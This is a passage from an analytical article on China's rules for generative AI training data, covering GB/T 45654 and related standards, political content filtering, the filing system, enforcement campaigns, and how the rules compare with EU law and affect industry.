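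Critics object that the filter also removes political content. According to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, safety in the draft included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering content about China. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes the draft of GB/T 45654 as primarily aimed at content the Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples include pornography, bullying, hate speech, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many governments and companies outside China also restrict the first four, so that description is rather loose.

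GB/T 45654 gives the political risks weight out of proportion to their number. It calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the "socialist core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for commercial wrongs or violations of other people's rights.

The more serious criticism is that filtering training data hides the censorship. Users can see when a chatbot refuses a question, but a model that has learned only the permitted account of an event can give that account fluently, with no sign that anything is missing. The omission also remains in every copy of the model, including those run abroad without any output filter. How much is missing depends on how well the data filter works, and a corpus can pass the 96% check with a great deal of forbidden material still in it.

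The safety argument supports part of the list, but the political part needs a separate defence. Defenders can reply that Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible for output as content producers, so training on material they are not allowed to publish would be reckless. This explains why a company would filter its training data, but it does not make harm to the country's image the same sort of danger as a weapon recipe. A regulator could require filters for weapons, slurs and poisoned data without including political criticism.

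Newer rules make the political requirement more explicit. China's interim measures on human-like AI services, which cover companion chatbots and took effect on 15 July 2026, require training data to meet the demands of socialist core values. Article 11, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, also requires providers to prevent data poisoning, increase diversity and assess the safety of synthetic data. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the draft measures built values into the data pipeline instead of relying only on output filters. The draft also called for datasets to reflect traditional Chinese culture, but the final Article 11 does not mention this.

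Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes turning a requirement that data be consistent with socialist core values into concrete compliance measures as a major challenge. Providers will probably use the eight risks that GB/T 45654 lists under socialist core values, and treat data that contains none of them as compliant.

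## Enforcement and the place of the rules in Chinese AI governance

A provider is normally the first to check its training data. It applies the tests in GB/T 45654, or pays an outside body to apply them, and reports the results to the authorities when it files its service. TC260-003, the standard's predecessor, directed providers to submit an assessment report with the filing. Officials can then test the service themselves and inspect the provider after launch.

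### From self-assessment to inspection

Providers file through their local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. Companies that only call a filed model, for instance through a programming interface, register with the local office instead. Every launched app must show which filed or registered service it uses, with the model's name and number.

Using a filed model is presumably the easiest way for a company that did no training itself to prove that its foundation model has a lawful source. The filing number is little evidence of whether the model's developer copied pirated books or had a legal ground for using personal information.

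Local offices had registered 955 apps or functions by 31 October 2026, in addition to the 1,245 services filed by then, according to 国家网信办 (the CAC). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings and 435 registrations for the end of 2025, so filings grew by two-thirds in ten months and registrations more than doubled. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that 216 models had completed filing in Beijing by February 2026, and that officials there offer companies one-on-one guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months.

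Officials can test a chatbot far more easily than they can test the data behind it. GB/T 45654 requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of the 31 listed risks, and an official can check this by typing in questions and reading the answers. An official who wanted to repeat the 4,000-item check on training data would need staff to read the sample and access to the company's corpus. Regulators may therefore test outputs themselves but rely on the provider's own report for the training data.

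A recommended standard gets most of its force from the filing, since the provider of a public chatbot normally has to file before launch and the scope of GB/T 45654 includes serving as a reference for the officials who oversee such services. TC260-003 was never legally mandatory, but a company waiting for its filing to go through would probably have treated it as if it were. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes it as a set of "mandatory technical standards".

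The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works somewhat similarly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they meet binding duties, while those that don't sign must show equivalent compliance by other means.

After a service launches, Article 19 lets inspectors ask where its training data came from. Local offices choose their own methods. Guangdong combines automated patrols, manual review, site visits and formal talks with companies, according to the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), its report on the first phase of a national campaign against AI misuse.

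### What regulators have acted on

Most of the published enforcement comes from such campaigns, in which the CAC sets priorities and local offices carry them out over a few months. The 2025 campaign began on 30 April, and its targets included the use of information that infringes intellectual property or privacy rights (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse*). That wording could cover training data, but the first phase mainly targeted face-swapping, voice-swapping and poor labelling of AI content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), which puts the phase's total at more than 3,500 AI products.

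The 2026 campaign covered training data more explicitly. At its launch, the CAC planned to examine models' registration, safety review and training dataset security, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). By July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. In early September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gave a figure of more than 2,400 websites and apps. That figure apparently covers only the second phase, since it is far below the July total and the listed targets match those the CAC had set for that phase.

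| Problem | Published action in the 2026 campaign |
|---|---|
| Training data | Nine open-source datasets removed; corrections in Zhejiang covering the security of training data, among other things |
| Missing filing or registration | A first-phase priority, with no separate figure |
| Outputs and accounts | Over 11 million pieces of content removed and 75,000 accounts acted against across both phases |
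| Missing labels on AI content | A first-phase priority, with no separate figure |

The CAC's examples of penalties in September all concerned outputs and accounts. Those penalised included people who impersonated public figures with swapped faces and voices, and platforms whose AI agents produced sexual material or other content harmful to minors. Neither phase's published results name a provider penalised for its training data, and no published penalty appears to be based on Article 7.

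Regulators may still be enforcing the article, because a local office can issue the lighter measures in Article 21, such as a warning or an order to correct the problem, without announcing them. The corrections in Zhejiang may well have been measures of this kind. But without a published case, other companies cannot learn how much checking counts as "effective measures", or whether a provider that was deceived by a dataset's licence would escape blame.

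The removal of the nine datasets is the most concrete action on training data, but it is weak evidence of how the CAC applies Article 7. The CAC did not name the datasets, describe their faults or identify the law it applied. The publisher of an open dataset may not be a provider, in which case the Interim Measures would not apply to them. Removing a dataset stops new downloads but does not affect models already trained on it.

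An enforcement campaign can prioritize work that the standards treat as optional, as happened with data poisoning. GB/T 45652 makes filtering out poisoned data optional, but the CAC made poisoning a main target of the campaign's first phase, and Jiangsu province invited the public to report it. The CAC then praised DeepSeek for building anomaly detection into its data collection and preprocessing to stop malicious samples. A company that had relied only on the standard's scoring rules could have skipped this work and been at risk of enforcement a year later.

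App stores have also begun helping to enforce the rules. Huawei's store now checks whether generative AI apps have completed filing, and the phone makers' stores have started rechecking apps they already list. Stores can easily spot a missing filing, but they have no practical way to find out whether an app's model was trained on stolen data.

### Evidence that the rules change models

The CAC credits the 2026 campaign with changing company behaviour. It told Xinhua that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had "tightened review of training and output content". This is the most direct official statement that regulatory pressure has reached the training data of major chatbots. However, the CAC has an interest in presenting its own campaign as a success, and it gave no figures for what the companies removed or how their models changed.

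Outsiders can test the models themselves by asking political questions and counting refusals or slanted answers. Such a test can show that a chatbot censors, but it cannot show that a data filter is the cause. At least five things could produce the same silence about the 1989 crackdown:

- Chinese websites had already deleted most accounts of it before any crawler arrived.
- The provider filtered accounts of it out of the training data.
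- Fine-tuning taught the model to decline the question.
- Hidden instructions in the app tell the model to avoid the subject.
- A separate filter blocks the model's answer before the user sees it.

GB/T 45654 itself encourages several of these. It suggests fine-tuning on safety data as one way to make a model safer, and it requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly meant to draw out forbidden content. If a provider follows the standard, its model's refusals will therefore have more than one cause.

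A researcher can separate some of the causes if the company releases the model for download. Suppose the public app refuses 40 of 100 political questions, while the downloaded chat model refuses 25. The app's instructions and output filter probably account for most of the difference. Suppose the company has also released the base model, the version produced by pre-training, and it can accurately complete accounts of 90 of the 100 subjects. Then most of the 25 refusals come from fine-tuning, because the model had learned the facts and was later trained not to give them.

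It is still unclear why the base model lacks information about the ten subjects. The provider may have filtered them out, the web may have contained little about them, or the model may be too small to retain them. To isolate the filter's effect, someone would have to train two models on the same corpus, one with the filter and one without, and almost nobody outside the company has the data to do so.

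Regulators who test mainly outputs face the same difficulty. A chatbot can pass the 90% test because its training data was clean, or because a good filter blocks the bad outputs of a model trained on dirty data. A company that cares only about passing the filing might choose the filter, since it is cheaper to change than a corpus of billions of items.

CSET's doubt about enforcing the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 seems well founded for the data checks, because a careful audit takes time and a company racing to release a model can skimp on it with little chance of being caught. The doubt is less convincing for the filing itself and for outputs, which officials and app stores can check from outside. The rush to release may even help the regulator there, since a company in a hurry has more to lose from a delayed filing.

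### Companies as drafters

The system has a short binding rule, a long technical standard and a check before release. The Interim Measures took about three months to go from public draft to publication, far less time than a statute takes. Zou and Zhang note that regulators often use "interim" rules to try out an approach before making a more lasting law. Working this quickly left the Measures vague, and the standards then had to supply the missing detail.

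GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations, more than half of them companies. They include large technology companies such as Baidu and the model developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, ModelBest and iFlytek. The rest are state bodies, universities and research institutes. The first two organisations listed are state bodies, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

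It helps to involve companies in drafting the standard because engineers who build corpora know which checks are possible, and a standard that no company could meet would lead to false reports. The risk is that companies write tests they already pass. They would benefit from the generous 4% allowance for illegal and unhealthy information and from the absence of any threshold for truthfulness. But a web-scale developer seems unlikely to have asked for the personal information audit, in which one bad item out of 4,000 means failure. Without the drafting records, it is impossible to tell which organisation wanted which provision.

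Company involvement also makes industry approval harder to interpret. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) quotes Shen Juncheng, a MiniMax employee, praising recent AI policy for giving equal emphasis to development and governance. A Shen Juncheng is among the main drafters of GB/T 45654. If they are the same person, the praise comes from someone who helped write the rules.

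The public has had some influence too, mainly through the 2023 consultation. Besides changing Article 7, the drafters dropped a rule that would have required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content. Zou and Zhang take this as evidence that Chinese AI regulation is less "top-down" than many outsiders assume.

The pre-release check targets a particular set of harms. Zhang and colleagues note that current Chinese rules mostly address content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They also see the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capabilities. This seems to be weak evidence, because the thresholds measure how often forbidden content appears, and a model could pass all of them while being very good at designing a pathogen.

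### What later law took up

Later instruments have repeated parts of Article 7 without replacing it. The State Council's Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since 1 January 2025, require generative AI providers to strengthen security management of their training data and its processing. The State Council ranks above the ministries that issued the Interim Measures, so this duty has greater legal force. But it is narrower than Article 7 and does not mention accuracy or diversity.

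Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, is the law's first provision on AI. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng quotes it in an article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. The provision commits the state to building "training-data resources" and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Zou reads it as writing into statute the balance between development and security that the Interim Measures had already struck. On training data, however, the provision favours development, because it treats data as infrastructure for the state to expand and adds no condition on how companies obtain it.

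The July 2026 measures on human-like AI services are closer to Article 7 because they apply its approach to data to a particular product. Few such services were filed in the first months. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 includes one among 133 new services.

China still has no general AI statute, although the State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023. Instead, the authorities have issued about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to an official at the China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that manages Chinese domain names. Providers now have to consult several regulations to find all their data duties, though the Interim Measures remain the most complete statement of them.

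None of these instruments requires a provider to publish an account of its training data, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act's provisions on these models have applied since August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A novelist can learn from the summary which large datasets and websites went into a model, though not whether a particular novel did. In China, the same novelist would have to rely on inspectors, or sue and use the Supreme People's Court's evidence rule. Inspectors may see much more than the EU summary contains, including labelling rules, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that companies do not ordinarily lose trade secret protection by giving information to officials. The Chinese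 arrangement protects companies better, but people whose work or personal information is in the data depend on an official taking an interest.

### Help or burden for industry

Those who think the rules favour industry can point to the exemption for private research, the softened duties in the final text, the lack of published penalties and public funding for data. Shanghai offers "corpus vouchers", which subsidise companies that buy high-quality training data from unrelated suppliers (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). A national plan finalised in June 2026 aims to produce more and better datasets for particular industries. The draft, translated by CSET as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI.

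Critics reply that regulation helped create the bottleneck. 林 (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, finds Chinese training data too scarce, poor in quality and scattered, and lists regulatory policy, the commercial environment and the limited use of public data among the causes. 王, 何 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, studied local governments trying to build and share public corpora. They describe four obstacles. Officials do not understand the task, are unwilling to do it, are unable to do it, or are afraid to do it because of worries about safety and compliance. An official gets more blame for releasing a corpus that contains something forbidden than credit for releasing one that helps a company.

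Excessive filtering may also weaken a model's abilities, according to earlier research cited by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *MASCRDM*. They propose checking each batch of data during fine-tuning and rewriting biased examples, or giving them less weight, so that the developer does not lose a whole batch over a few bad items. Their method covers only discrimination and bias, and it would not excuse a provider from the standard's requirement to filter all data beforehand.

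Other critics object to the range of providers' duties, because the Measures hold them responsible both as producers of the content and as operators of the service. Zou and Zhang defend this, arguing that providers' choices in pre-training and fine-tuning directly shape what a model generates. Their argument is strongest for a company that trained its own model. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model made none of those choices and has few ways to check them.

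The growth in filings is evidence against the claim that the rules are stifling the industry, but filings don't count companies that gave up or never tried. The burden probably falls unevenly. Reading 4,000 items by hand costs a start-up about as much as it costs Alibaba, which was also among the drafters. The greatest help to smaller companies may be certainty, through an answer on copyright or a published case showing how much checking is enough.

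林 proposes an exemption from intellectual property rules and a principle of "lenient entry, strict exit" (宽进严出), under which regulators would relax controls on training data and concentrate on outputs. Published enforcement already works much like this, since nearly all the named penalties concern outputs. Writing the principle into law would cut companies' costs and let them train on a wider range of material. It would also give them less reason to record where their data came from, and a novelist or a patient whose words were used in training would find it harder to prove it.
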